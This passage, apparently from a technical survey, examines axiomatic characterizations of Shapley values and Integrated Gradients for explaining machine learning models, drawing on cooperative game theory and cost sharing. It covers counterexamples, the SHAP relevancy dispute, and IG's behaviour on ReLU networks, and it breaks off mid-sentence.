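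Marginality rules out equal division even in games where no player is a dummy. In the game above, the players earn 1 and 9 alone and 10 together. Suppose that in a second game they earn 1 each alone and 2 together. Player 1 adds 1 to every coalition in both games, so marginality requires the same share in both, but equal division gives player 1 a share of 5 in the first game and 1 in the second. Young's theorem accordingly holds for strictly monotone games.

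Symmetry is still necessary. Lundberg and Lee claimed that the other conditions make it redundant, but Sundararajan and Najmi give a counterexample, a method that adds the features in one fixed order and credits each with its marginal contribution. For $x_1x_2x_3$, with all three features equal to 1 in the input, this method gives all the credit to the last feature added. It satisfies the three conditions that Lundberg and Lee kept.

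Pintér's proof of Young's theorem links a game to others in which more of the players are interchangeable. In the previous section, a chain through the games $w$ and $z$ gave player 2 a share of $\tfrac32$ in $v$. Finding player 3's share takes a different intermediate game, in which $\{1,2\}$, $\{1,3\}$ and $\{2,3\}$ earn 2, 1 and 2, and all three players together earn 2. Player 2 adds the same amounts in this game as in $z$, where everyone gets 1, so by marginality player 2 gets 1 here too. Players 1 and 3 are interchangeable, so they split the remaining 1 equally and get $\tfrac12$ each. Player 3 adds the same amounts here as in $v$, and so also gets $\tfrac12$ in $v$. Efficiency then leaves 1 for player 1 in $v$.

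This works in general only if the class is closed, meaning that for any game in the class, any group of players who are interchangeable in it, and any player $k$ outside the group, the class also contains a game in which $k$ makes the same marginal contributions and is interchangeable with the group. Pintér proves closure for monotone, convex, concave and additive games and for several others. It fails for superadditive games with four players. In his example, players 1, 2 and 3 earn nothing alone and player 4 earns 10, every pair earns 51, every three players earn 62, and all four earn 103. To make player 4 interchangeable with the others without changing what player 4 adds, each player has to earn 10 alone, each pair 61, each three players 72, and all four 113. Two separate pairs then earn 122 in total, more than the four earn together, so the new game isn't superadditive.

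Young's own proof still covers superadditive games, and Pintér also found a way around the gap. He increases the earnings of the coalitions without player $k$ so steeply that the game is strictly convex after two such changes, and the class of strictly convex games is closed.

| Class of games, three or more players | Shapley's axioms | Young's axioms | Closure condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotone, convex, concave, additive | unique | unique | holds |
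| Strictly monotone, strictly convex, strictly concave | not unique | unique | holds |
| Weakly superadditive, weakly subadditive (only single players join) | unique | unique | holds |
| Strict versions of these two | not unique | unique | holds |
| Superadditive, subadditive | unique | unique | fails from four players |
| Strictly superadditive, strictly subadditive | not unique | unique | fails from four players |
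| Essential (all together earn more than the sum of what each earns alone) | unique | unique | fails |

Neyman's *Uniqueness of the Shapley value* (1989) proves uniqueness on a much smaller class than any of these. The class contains only the games that one can build by adding and subtracting a single game and its subgames.

### Markets and votes

Pintér and Radványi (2011) point out in *The Shapley value for shortest path games* that the games that arise from dividing the profit of transporting goods through a network are exactly the monotone games. Both theorems therefore apply to them.

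An assignment game models a market for indivisible goods in which each seller owns one good and each buyer wants one. A coalition earns the largest total value that its members can create by trading in pairs. *On Axiomatizations of the Shapley Value for Assignment Games* (van den Brink and Pintér, 2012) shows that neither Shapley's nor Young's axioms single out the Shapley value on this class, except in the trivial case of one buyer and one seller. Two other well-known axiomatizations also fail. The paper's rival solution averages a player's marginal contributions over only the orders in which all buyers arrive before all sellers or all sellers before all buyers.

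Suppose two buyers value a single seller's good at 1 and 2. The rival solution gives the buyers $\tfrac14$ and $\tfrac34$ and the seller 1, while the Shapley value gives them $\tfrac16$, $\tfrac23$ and $\tfrac76$. Symmetry doesn't distinguish the two solutions, because a buyer and a seller are interchangeable only if neither can trade profitably with anyone else, and then both solutions split the gain equally. The only unanimity games in the class are those for one buyer and one seller, which are too few for Shapley's proof to work.

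Van den Brink and Pintér restore uniqueness with axioms that suit a market. The first requires a group that can't trade profitably with outsiders to divide exactly what it earns. The second requires that when one buyer's valuation of one seller's good changes, the payoffs of that buyer and that seller change by the same amount. If the first buyer's valuation rises from 0 to 1 in the example, the Shapley value raises both payoffs by $\tfrac16$, while the rival solution gives the buyer $\tfrac14$ more and the seller nothing more.

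Voting produces simple games, in which every coalition either wins and earns 1 or loses and earns 0. Adding two such games usually gives a total of 2 to the coalition of all players, so the sum isn't a simple game and additivity has almost nothing to apply to. Dubey replaced it with the transfer axiom. Write $v\vee w$ for the game in which a coalition wins if it wins in at least one of $v$ and $w$, and $v\wedge w$ for the game in which it has to win in both. The axiom is

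$$\psi(v\vee w)+\psi(v\wedge w)=\psi(v)+\psi(w).$$

Suppose player 1 wins together with either player 2 or player 3. This game is $u_{\{1,2\}}\vee u_{\{1,3\}}$, and the corresponding $\wedge$ game is $u_{\{1,2,3\}}$. The shares are therefore

$$(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,0)+(\tfrac12,0,\tfrac12)-(\tfrac13,\tfrac13,\tfrac13)=(\tfrac23,\tfrac16,\tfrac16).$$

Repeating this step reaches every monotone simple game, since each one can be built from the unanimity games of its minimal winning coalitions. *Alternative axiomatic characterizations of the Shapley and Banzhaf values* (1995) extends the result to simple games that aren't monotone. The game theorist Malawski objects that the transfer axiom is mathematically convenient but has no natural interpretation.

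### The games that a model induces

Which of these classes matters for attribution depends on the model and on how one turns it into a game. If every feature differs between input and baseline, the single-baseline game uses the values of $f$ at the $2^n$ corners of the box between them. A flexible enough network with real-valued output can take any values at those corners, so every game occurs and Shapley's theorem applies in full. But if we only allow networks whose output rises strictly with every feature, and the input exceeds the baseline in every feature, then all the games are strictly monotone and equal division again satisfies Shapley's axioms.

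A yes-or-no classifier that outputs 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input induces a simple game, though not necessarily a monotone one. The usual argument for linearity doesn't apply, because the average of two yes-or-no classifiers generally isn't a yes-or-no classifier. The transfer axiom has a clearer meaning here than in Malawski's setting. From any two classifiers, we can build one that accepts an input if both accept it and another that accepts it if at least one does. The new pair contains as many classifiers that accept a given input as the old pair does, and the axiom requires each feature's total attribution over the pair to stay the same too.

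Converting a model to a game also discards information. *Game Representations and Extensions of the Shapley Value* points out that Shapley's 1951 working paper included an "Axiom I", which states that the value depends only on what each coalition earns, not on how it earns it. Game theorists stopped stating this axiom once they identified a game with the function $v$, but in attribution it is a substantial assumption. With baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$, the models $x_1x_2$ and $x_1^{100}x_2$ induce the same game, so any method that depends only on the game must give them the same attributions, whereas IG gives them different ones. Even if the class of games is complete, the theorem therefore selects the Shapley value only among methods that depend only on the model's values at the corners.

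### One model, many Shapley values

Different ways of removing features turn the same model into different games, and each game has its own Shapley value. Suppose half of all applicants have both a steady income and a clean repayment record ($x_1=x_2=1$) and the other half have neither. The table gives the Shapley value for an applicant who has both.

| Values for the absent features | $f=x_1$ | $f=x_1x_2$ |
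|---|---|---|
| Baseline $(0,0)$ | $(1,0)$ | $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ |
| Taken together from a random applicant | $(\tfrac12,0)$ | $(\tfrac14,\tfrac14)$ |
| Drawn separately for each feature | $(\tfrac12,0)$ | $(\tfrac38,\tfrac38)$ |
| Averaged over applicants who share the present features | $(\tfrac14,\tfrac14)$ | $(\tfrac14,\tfrac14)$ |

The last row uses the game that defines SHAP, which is built from conditional expectations. For $f=x_1$, the Shapley value of this game gives a quarter of a point to the repayment record, which the model ignores. The record isn't a dummy in the game, because a clean record reveals that the applicant also has a steady income.

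Sundararajan and Najmi emphasize that Shapley's axioms hold for the game $v$, while people want to read them as statements about the model $f$. They trained a linear model to predict the progress of diabetes, and it used only three of ten features. With conditional expectations from the training data, the other seven also received nonzero attributions. They report failures of linearity as well, but their worked example depends on treating each component model as a function of one feature and the sum as a function of two. If both features are players throughout, the attributions do add up, so the example shows a failure of separability rather than linearity.

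Conditional expectations can even bring back equal division. Suppose none of an applicant's feature values occurs anywhere else in the training data. Any one of them then identifies the applicant, so in each ordering the first feature gets the entire difference from the average prediction and the rest get nothing. Each feature comes first equally often, so all features get the same share, whatever the model computes. Sundararajan and Najmi note that a tiny amount of noise in the data is enough to cause this.

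"The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation" states the axioms for the model $f$ instead of for the game. It proves that, under some technical conditions, the Shapley value of the single-baseline game is the only method that satisfies linearity, dummy, symmetry, demand monotonicity and affine scale invariance for all attribution problems. (Affine scale invariance means that switching a temperature from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change its attribution.) Unlike Shapley's theorem, this one covers the choice of game, but it leaves the choice of baseline open.

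Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, put axioms on the step from model to game instead. They were concerned that both the single-baseline game and conditional expectations let someone hide a model's bias by changing its output only on inputs that hardly ever occur. They therefore require that such a change have a limited effect on the game. They also require, among other things, linearity both in the model and in the data density $p$. Exactly one game satisfies their axioms:

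$$v(S)=f(x_S,x'_{N\setminus S})\;p(x_S,x'_{N\setminus S}).$$

Yeh and colleagues altered a biased model in this way on census data, and the attribution to sex fell sharply under the older games but hardly changed under theirs. But their game's attributions sum to $f(x)p(x)-f(x')p(x')$, which isn't the change in the model's output. Even a model that always outputs 1 gets nonzero attributions if the input is more common than the baseline. A user who wants completeness in the usual sense, or zero attribution for features the model ignores, has reason to reject the axioms behind this uniqueness result.

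### The dispute over yes-or-no classifiers

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) argues that exact Shapley values can mislead even for classifiers small enough to check by hand. Its criterion is feature relevancy. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of features whose values guarantee the classifier's output, whatever the other features are. A set is minimal if dropping any feature from it would lose that guarantee.

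For example, suppose a bank approves everyone who has a steady income or a clean record, and all four combinations are equally common. For an applicant with the income but not the record, the income alone guarantees approval, so the record is irrelevant. SHAP nevertheless gives $\tfrac38$ to income and $-\tfrac18$ to the record. SHAP can also give zero to a relevant feature. Suppose the output is $x_2$ if $x_1=1$ and $x_3$ if $x_1=0$, with all combinations again equally common. At the input $(1,1,1)$, SHAP gives $(0,\tfrac38,\tfrac18)$. But $x_1$ is relevant, because $x_1=1$ and $x_2=1$ together guarantee an output of 1, and neither does so alone.

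*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) describes worse cases, in which an irrelevant feature has a nonzero value while a relevant one has zero. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) concludes that using Shapley values in high-risk areas will lead people to overlook important features. It also cites experiments that found little or no correlation between exact Shapley values and the output of the SHAP software, so a defence of the exact values wouldn't necessarily apply to the numbers people use.

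These examples are consistent with Shapley's theorem, but they show that the SHAP game measures something other than relevancy. The $-\tfrac18$ for the missing record has a sensible meaning, since applicants without a clean record are approved less often on average, but it misleads someone who wants to know what guaranteed this approval. Whether the examples count against SHAP therefore depends on whether the user is asking about average approval or about what guaranteed this one.

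The critics have since extended their results. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) proves that such classifiers exist for every number of features above a small minimum, and finds similar problems in regression models, including models whose output can't change abruptly. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) adds examples with real-valued inputs and outputs, including a family of continuous models. So the problem doesn't come from the small class of games that yes-or-no classifiers induce.

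One reply is to keep the Shapley value and change the game so that a coalition of features wins if their values guarantee the output. This is a monotone simple game, and its dummies are exactly the irrelevant features. In the income-or-record example, the attributions are $(1,0)$. In the example with two tests, $x_2$ wins together with either $x_1$ or $x_3$, so the attributions are $(\tfrac16,\tfrac23,\tfrac16)$ and every relevant feature gets a positive share. The attributions now sum to 1 instead of the difference from the average output. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) proposes other games with the same aim, but points out that deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-hard even for very simple kinds of classifier. No method that respects relevancy can therefore run in polynomial time for all such classifiers unless P = NP.

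## Integrated Gradients and a theorem borrowed from cost sharing

The Shapley value of the single-baseline game depends only on the model's outputs at the corners of the box between baseline and input. IG also depends on how the output changes inside the box, so an axiomatic argument for it needs a theorem about continuous quantities. Economists had proved such a theorem for cost sharing, and the first axiomatic argument for IG used it.

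### Friedman's theorem

In cost sharing, $f(x)$ is the cost of meeting several people's demands $x=(x_1,\dots,x_n)$, and a method divides this cost among them. Eric Friedman, an economist at Rutgers University, showed that every additive method that satisfies dummy is an average of path methods. The version he published in 2004, which Lundstrom and colleagues restate, makes these assumptions:

- The cost function has continuous derivatives.
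- Zero demand costs nothing, and the cost never falls when someone demands more.
- The baseline is zero demand.
- Nobody's share is negative.

Under these assumptions, a method satisfies completeness, additivity and dummy exactly when it has the form

$$A(x,0,f)=\int A^\gamma(x,0,f)\,d\mu_x(\gamma),$$

where $\mu_x$ is a probability distribution over the monotone paths from $0$ to $x$. (A path is monotone if no feature ever reverses direction on the way.) The distribution may depend on $x$, but it has to be the same for every cost function. IG puts all the probability on the diagonal, and the Shapley value spreads it equally over the $n!$ paths along the edges of the box.

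Paths appear partly because the axioms limit how $A_i$ can depend on $f$. If two functions have the same partial derivative with respect to feature $i$ everywhere, their difference doesn't depend on that feature. By the dummy axiom, feature $i$ gets zero attribution for the difference, so by linearity it gets the same attribution for both functions. $A_i$ therefore depends on $f$ only through $\partial_i f$. Because shares are never negative, $A_i$ is a weighted sum of values of $\partial_i f$, with non-negative weights, and completeness forces the weights for different features to fit together into paths.

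### The claim about deep networks

Sundararajan and colleagues relied on this theorem when they claimed that only path methods always satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness. They gave no proof of their own, because they took attribution with a zero baseline to be the same mathematical problem as cost sharing. The claim has to allow averages of path methods too, since an average of methods that satisfy these axioms also satisfies them. Even on this reading, Lundstrom and colleagues found that the two problems differ:

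| | Friedman's theorem | Deep networks |
|---|---|---|
| Function | smooth, never decreasing | may have creases, may decrease |
| Baseline | zero, with output zero | any input, with any output |
| Attributions | never negative | positive or negative |

The last row makes the claim false. Suppose a method attributes $f=x_1x_2$ from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ along the path

$$(0,0)\to(0,1)\to(1,1)\to(1,0)\to(0,0)\to(0,1)\to(1,1),$$

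which goes once around the square before it heads for the input. Feature 1 gains 1 each time it moves from 0 to 1 along the top edge, where $x_2=1$, and it does this twice. Feature 2 loses 1 when it moves from 1 back to 0 along the right edge, where $x_1=1$. The remaining legs contribute nothing, because on each of them the feature that stays still is zero. The attributions are therefore $(2,-1)$.

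This method satisfies all three axioms because its attributions sum to the change in output, the integral is linear in $f$, and a feature without influence has a zero derivative along the whole path. But no average of monotone paths could give $(2,-1)$, because $x_1x_2$ never decreases when a feature increases. Each further lap around the square adds $(1,-1)$. The attributions $(7,-6)$ from the ladder of classes, where $p=7$, correspond to six laps.

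Since $x_1x_2$ is an ordinary cost function, the looping path also satisfies the three axioms on Friedman's class. Only the requirement that shares are never negative excludes it there. Friedman could build this requirement into the definition of a cost share, but nobody can impose it on networks, because completeness requires a negative attribution whenever the output falls. So when Sundararajan and colleagues moved to the larger class, they lost a condition that wasn't on their list of axioms but had excluded the looping paths.

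Looping paths can also violate sensitivity(a), one of the two conditions Sundararajan and colleagues started from. Lundstrom and colleagues' counterexample uses the path $(0,0)\to(0,1)\to(1,1)\to(1,0)$, which gives $x_1x_2$ the attributions $(1,-1)$ although the output is 0 at both ends. For $f=x_1(1-x_2)$, the output rises from 0 to 1 and only feature 1 differs between the baseline and the input, but the same path gives $(0,1)$, so feature 2 gets all the attribution. For path methods, completeness guarantees sensitivity(a) only if the paths are monotone, whereas Sundararajan and colleagues had argued for the guarantee without that restriction.

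Lundstrom and colleagues left open whether averages of path methods are the only methods that satisfy the axioms when looping paths are allowed. Any such result would still need to limit the length of the paths. If a random path makes $2^k$ laps with probability $1/2^k$, for $k=1,2,3,\dots$, the average number of laps is infinite, and the average attribution can be infinite too.

### Non-decreasing positivity

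The repair is to require non-negative attributions only where they make sense. Call $f$ non-decreasing from $x'$ to $x$ if it never falls along any monotone path from $x'$ to $x$. Non-decreasing positivity (NDP) then requires

$$f\text{ non-decreasing from }x'\text{ to }x\;\Longrightarrow\;A_i(x,x',f)\ge 0\text{ for every }i.$$

The looping path fails this test on $x_1x_2$. Lundstrom and colleagues proved that for networks with continuous derivatives, a method satisfies completeness, linearity, dummy and NDP exactly when it is an average of monotone path methods.

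The main step of their proof turns an arbitrary network into a cost function by adding a linear term. Take $f=x_1(1-x_2)$ from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$. It falls as $x_2$ rises, but its derivative with respect to $x_2$ is $-x_1$, which is never below $-1$. So $f+x_2$ never falls, and Friedman's theorem applies to it. It also applies to $x_2$ alone, which has the attributions $(0,1)$. Linearity then gives

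$$A(f)=A(f+x_2)-(0,1).$$

The derivatives of any smooth $f$ are bounded on the box between baseline and input, so $f+c\cdot x$ is non-decreasing there if the coefficients $c_i$ are large enough. The linear term contributes the same amount, $c_i(x_i-x_i')$, to feature $i$ on every monotone path. Subtracting this amount from the average path attribution of $f+c\cdot x$ leaves the average path attribution of $f$ over the same distribution of paths.

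For $x_1(1-x_2)$, the result restricts the attributions to $(s,-s)$ with $s$ between 0 and 1. IG gives $(\tfrac12,-\tfrac12)$. The looping path gives $(-1,1)$, which gets both signs wrong, since increasing $x_1$ never lowers the output and increasing $x_2$ never raises it.

Before applying Friedman's theorem, Lundstrom and colleagues also have to show that attributions depend only on the model's behaviour inside the box. Suppose $f$ and $g$ agree there. Then $f-g$ and $g-f$ are both zero in the box, so both are non-decreasing from baseline to input. By NDP, neither has a negative attribution. By linearity, the attributions of $g-f$ are the negatives of those of $f-g$, so all of them are zero, and $f$ and $g$ have the same attributions.

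A uniqueness theorem for one class of functions usually determines a method's attributions only on that class, not on the rest of a larger class. Here linearity extends the result to all smooth functions on the box, because each is the difference of two cost functions. ReLU networks need one more step because their derivatives jump. The proof bounds each derivative from below and above with polynomials, and non-decreasing positivity (NDP) turns these bounds into bounds on the attributions. The two bounds meet at the path average unless the paths run along creases, where the derivatives jump.

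Sundararajan and Najmi had used a similar decomposition two years earlier. They claimed that linearity and affine scale invariance are enough to write any attribution as the difference of two cost-sharing solutions. Lundstrom and colleagues refute this with a one-feature method that reverses every sign, $A(x,x',f)=f(x')-f(x)$. It is linear and doesn't depend on units, but it gives a negative share to someone whose demand raises the cost. The method breaks completeness, which Sundararajan and Najmi regard as part of the attribution problem itself, so it is a counterexample to their reduction to cost sharing but not to their conclusions. Still, their uniqueness proofs for IG and for the single-baseline Shapley value both depend on the reduction, so both have this gap. Adding NDP repairs the reduction.

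### Symmetry doesn't force a straight line

Even with NDP, the theorem allows infinitely many methods. Sundararajan and colleagues gave a second argument for IG, which is that among methods that use a single path, only the straight line preserves symmetry. To prove this, they suppose that one feature gets ahead of another for a while on the way from $(0,\dots,0)$ to $(1,\dots,1)$. They then construct a symmetric function that changes only during that stretch. The lagging feature has the larger derivative, so the two attributions differ.

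The proof is sound for that baseline and input, but the conclusion doesn't extend to others. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, point out that the symmetry axiom applies only when the two features have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline. Otherwise the axiom doesn't constrain the path's shape. They describe a path that isn't straight, though they call it artificial and see no reason to prefer it to a straight line.

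Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give a simpler example,

$$\gamma_i(t)=x_i'+(x_i-x_i')\,t^{(x_i-x_i')^2}.$$

From $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, this is the diagonal. From $(0,0)$ to $(1,2)$, it is the curve $(t,2t^4)$, and for $f=x_1x_2$ the attributions are

$$\int_0^1 2t^4\,dt=\tfrac25\qquad\text{and}\qquad\int_0^1 t\cdot 8t^3\,dt=\tfrac85,$$

whereas IG gives each feature 1.

A stronger symmetry axiom doesn't single out Integrated Gradients either. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn considered requiring that swapping two interchangeable features in both input and baseline also swaps their attributions. Another method can satisfy this by taking a detour from the straight path for one particular pair of baseline and input, and the mirror image of that detour for the swapped pair.

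*Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) uses a curved path, adapted to the model to reduce noise in the attributions. Its argument for symmetry is that interchangeable features get equal attributions if their values stay equal along the whole path. But Friedman's theorem requires the same distribution of paths for every model. When the path depends on the model, the attribution of an average of two networks needn't be the average of their attributions, so linearity can fail.

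### Affine scale invariance

What finally straightens the path is affine scale invariance (ASI). Let $T$ change the units of one feature by replacing $x_i$ with $cx_i+d$, where $c\neq0$. The model that accepts the new units and computes the same output is $f\circ T^{-1}$, and the axiom requires

$$A(x,x',f)=A\big(T(x),\,T(x'),\,f\circ T^{-1}\big).$$

If a baseline and input differ in every feature, we can change the units of each feature so that they become $(0,\dots,0)$ and $(1,\dots,1)$. Symmetry then forces the path onto the diagonal, and changing the units back stretches the diagonal into the straight line from $x'$ to $x$. The curved path fails because its attributions depend on the units. If we measure $x_2$ in units twice as large, the input $(1,2)$ becomes $(1,1)$ and the model becomes $2x_1x_2$. The path is then straight, and the attributions change from $(\tfrac25,\tfrac85)$ to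 $(1,1)$.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that, among methods that use a single monotone path, only IG satisfies symmetry and ASI. They test the path on a function, built from two ReLUs, that equals $x_ix_j$ between two thresholds and is constant outside them. No analytic function can do this, because one that is constant on part of the box is constant on all of it. However, a smoothed version of the test function would work just as well.

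IG is unique only among methods that use a single path. The Shapley value also satisfies completeness, linearity, dummy, NDP, symmetry and ASI, as does every fixed mixture of it and IG. The main reason for using one path is computational. Sundararajan and colleagues report that IG usually needs between 20 and 300 gradient evaluations, while an image of 100 × 100 pixels has $10{,}000!$ edge paths, each of which takes 10,000 calls to the network. That is a good reason to use IG, but it doesn't show that IG divides the output more fairly than the Shapley value does.

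### The characterizations of IG

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn published their characterizations in 2025. Some hold only for analytic functions, while others also hold for networks with ReLU layers wherever IG is defined.

| Conditions | What they leave | Analytic functions | Networks with ReLU layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness, linearity, dummy, NDP | averages of monotone path methods | yes | yes, if almost all the paths spend no time on creases |
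| One monotone path, symmetry, ASI | IG | yes | yes |
| Completeness, linearity, NDP, ASI, proportionality | IG | yes | yes |
| Completeness, linearity, dummy, symmetric monotonicity | IG | yes | yes, with NDP added or the last axiom adapted to creases |
| Prescribed shares for products of powers, continuity of Taylor approximations | IG | yes | no |

The results for ReLU layers concern methods that also apply to all analytic functions. None of the theorems is about piecewise linear networks alone, and a method that is unique for a larger class of models may not be unique for a smaller one.

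*Symmetric monotonicity* comes from Young's work on cost allocation. It compares attributions per unit of change, across features as well as across models. If feature $i$ has no larger a derivative in $f$ than feature $j$ has in $g$, everywhere in the box, then

$$\frac{A_i(x,x',f)}{x_i-x_i'}\le\frac{A_j(x,x',g)}{x_j-x_j'}.$$

The axiom also gives zero to any feature that has the same value in input and baseline.

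This cross-model axiom settles the disputed case $x_1^{100}x_2$ with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$. The derivative with respect to $x_2$ is $x_1^{100}$, which is also the derivative of $\tfrac1{101}x_1^{101}$ with respect to $x_1$. The axiom therefore applies in both directions, and the two attributions must be equal. The function $\tfrac1{101}x_1^{101}$ depends only on feature 1, so by dummy and completeness that feature gets the whole change of $\tfrac1{101}$. Feature 2 therefore gets $\tfrac1{101}$ in $x_1^{100}x_2$, and completeness leaves $\tfrac{100}{101}$ for feature 1.

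These are IG's shares, and the same reasoning determines the share $q$ of $x_1^2x_2$ that the ladder of classes left undetermined. The reasoning works only if the class contains $x_1^{101}$, or $x_1^3$ in the case of $x_1^2x_2$. Someone who finds equal shares more natural for a product has to reject the comparison with this one-feature function.

The last characterization starts from how IG divides a product of powers of the features, with each feature measured from its baseline value. IG gives each feature a share of the product proportional to its exponent. The Taylor approximations of an analytic function around the baseline are weighted sums of such products, and the continuity axiom requires the attributions of these approximations to converge to those of the function.

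This can't work directly for ReLU networks. For example, the network $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-z)$ equals $z$ near the baseline 0, so all its Taylor approximations there are $z$. For the input 2 they give an attribution of 2, but the network's output rises by only 1. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn therefore approximate ReLU networks by smooth networks.

### Creases on the path

Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that IG is complete for every function that is continuous everywhere and differentiable almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas note that Cantor's staircase function is a counterexample. It climbs continuously from 0 to 1, but its derivative is zero almost everywhere, so IG would attribute nothing. Common networks don't behave this way because they are Lipschitz continuous, meaning that the output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input. But Lipschitz continuity doesn't guarantee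 completeness. The network also has to be differentiable almost everywhere *on the path*, and a path is thin enough to lie entirely within the set of points where the network isn't differentiable.

The standard example is $\max(x_1,x_2)$ between $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, where IG has no value. Software returns an answer nevertheless, because it usually takes the slope of ReLU at 0 to be 0. The answer depends on how the programmer wrote the function:

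| Implementation of $\max(x_1,x_2)$ | ReLU with slope 0 at 0 | Softplus instead of ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)+x_2$ | $(0,1)$ | $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ |
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1)+x_1$ | $(1,0)$ | $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ |

In the first row, the ReLU term contributes no slope on the diagonal, so only the $x_2$ outside it receives attribution. In the second row, only $x_1$ does. Two implementations of the same function thus get opposite attributions, and neither attribution satisfies symmetry. IG as mathematically defined satisfies implementation invariance, but the software doesn't satisfy it here.

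The last column replaces ReLU by the softplus function

$$s_\alpha(z)=\frac{\ln(1+e^{\alpha z})}{\alpha},$$

which is smooth and approaches ReLU as $\alpha$ grows. Its slope at 0 is $\tfrac12$ for every $\alpha$, so both implementations give $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, as symmetry and completeness require.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove a general result of this kind. Let $f_\alpha$ be the network $f$ with softplus in place of every ReLU. There is an open set $U$, which fills the whole box except for a set of volume zero, such that near each point of $U$ the network coincides with an analytic function, and the gradients of $f_\alpha$ converge there to the gradient of $f$. If almost all of the straight line from baseline to input lies in $U$, then

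$$\lim_{\alpha\to\infty}\mathrm{IG}(x,x',f_\alpha)=\mathrm{IG}(x,x',f).$$

For the maximum, the line lies entirely outside $U$, so the result doesn't apply, and the agreement in the table is partly luck. Applying ReLU twice has the same effect as applying it once, so $\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2))+x_2$ is another way to write the maximum. If softplus replaces both ReLUs, the inner function has value $\tfrac{\ln 2}{\alpha}$ and slope $\tfrac12$ at 0, and the outer function has slope $\tfrac23$ at that value. The product of the slopes is $\tfrac13$, so the attributions are $(\tfrac13,\tfrac23)$ for every $\alpha$. Smoothing therefore extends IG reliably only where IG already has a value, because on a crease the smoothed attributions can still depend on the implementation.

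Such ties can happen in image models. With a black baseline, a region of uniform colour stays uniform at every point of the straight-line path. A convolutional layer applies the same weights at each position, so its outputs at neighbouring positions inside that region are equal. If a max-pooling layer then takes the largest of these outputs, they are tied all along the path.

Inputs near a crease cause a different problem. Lundstrom and colleagues consider $|x_1-x_2|$ with baseline $(0,0)$ and two inputs that lie a distance $\varepsilon$ apart on either side of the diagonal:

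| Input | Output | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| $(1,\,1+\tfrac\varepsilon2)$ | $\tfrac\varepsilon2$ | $(-1,\,1+\tfrac\varepsilon2)$ |
| $(1,\,1-\tfrac\varepsilon2)$ | $\tfrac\varepsilon2$ | $(1,\,-1+\tfrac\varepsilon2)$ |

IG is defined in both cases, and the two outputs are equal and close to zero. Yet the attribution of feature 1 changes by 2, however small $\varepsilon$ is. So IG can fail to be Lipschitz continuous in the input even if the model is. Two almost identical applicants could get the same score but explanations with opposite signs.

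For smooth models, Lundstrom and colleagues prove a bound. If the gradient of $f$ is Lipschitz continuous with constant $L$, if $|\partial_i f|$ is at most $M$, and if feature $i$ ranges from $a_i$ to $b_i$, then $\mathrm{IG}_i$ is Lipschitz continuous in the input with constant at most

$$M+\frac{|b_i-a_i|}{2}\,L.$$

A softplus version of $|x_1-x_2|$ satisfies these conditions, but its $L$ grows in proportion to $\alpha$, so even a close approximation to the original function can have attributions that change very steeply near the diagonal.

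### Are these axioms as compelling for networks as for costs?

NDP carries over best. In cost sharing, it means that nobody gets paid for a demand that can only raise the cost. For a network, a negative attribution would similarly mislead if no feature could lower the output on the way from baseline to input. (The case is weaker for neurons in hidden layers, whose values can rise and fall again as the input moves along a straight line.)

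The premise of NDP rarely holds for an image model, because it requires that moving any pixel towards its input value never lower the output anywhere in the box. When it fails, NDP constrains the attributions for $f$ only through linearity, which relates them to the attributions for the artificial model $f+c\cdot x$. Someone who cares only about explaining $f$ could accept NDP and still ask why a judgment about $f+c\cdot x$ should matter.

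ASI is convincing for features such as temperature or income, which people measure in arbitrary units, but less so for pixels, which all share one scale. For pixels, the argument from units supports only invariance to rescaling all features by the same factor. The curved path from the symmetry example satisfies this weaker axiom, because multiplying both distances by the same factor changes the speed along the curve but not its shape. So the weaker axiom wouldn't single out IG, even among methods that use one monotone path.

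A stronger axiom than ASI would require attributions to stay the same under every increasing recoding of a feature. ASI covers only affine recodings, so it doesn't apply when engineers give a network the logarithm of income instead of income itself, as they often do. Suppose one network receives $x_1$ and $x_2$ and computes $x_1^{100}x_2$, while another receives $u=x_1^{100}$ in place of $x_1$ and computes $ux_2$. Their outputs are the same, but at the input $(1,1)$ IG gives $(\tfrac{100}{101},\tfrac1{101})$ for the first network and $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ for the second. The Shapley value gives $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ for both, so the stronger axiom would exclude IG and keep the Shapley value. This axiom seems about as reasonable as ASI for tabular data, where the choice between income and its logarithm is often a matter of convenience.

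Proportionality is the axiom that most obviously comes from economics. Friedman and Moulin (1999), in *Three methods to share joint costs or surplus*, call it average cost pricing for homogeneous goods. If everyone demands the same good and the cost depends only on the total demand, everyone should pay the same price per unit. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that this looks more sensible for costs than for models. A network's features are seldom the same kind of thing, and we wouldn't expect a loan model, for example, to depend only on the sum of an applicant's income and age.

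Together with ASI, though, proportionality applies to more than sums of like quantities. Rescaling the features extends it to every model of the form $f(x)=G(w_1x_1+\dots+w_nx_n)$, which includes logistic regression and any single neuron, and the attributions must then be proportional to $w_i(x_i-x_i')$. Suppose a bank converts the first loan score into a probability of repayment. Income added 40 points to the applicant's score and years in the job added 30, so the rise in probability must be divided 4 to 3 whatever the shape of the conversion, whereas the Shapley value's division depends on that shape. Many people would explain a logistic regression by dividing the rise in proportion to the points anyway.

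A deep network isn't a function of one weighted sum, but linearity extends the condition to other functions. For example,

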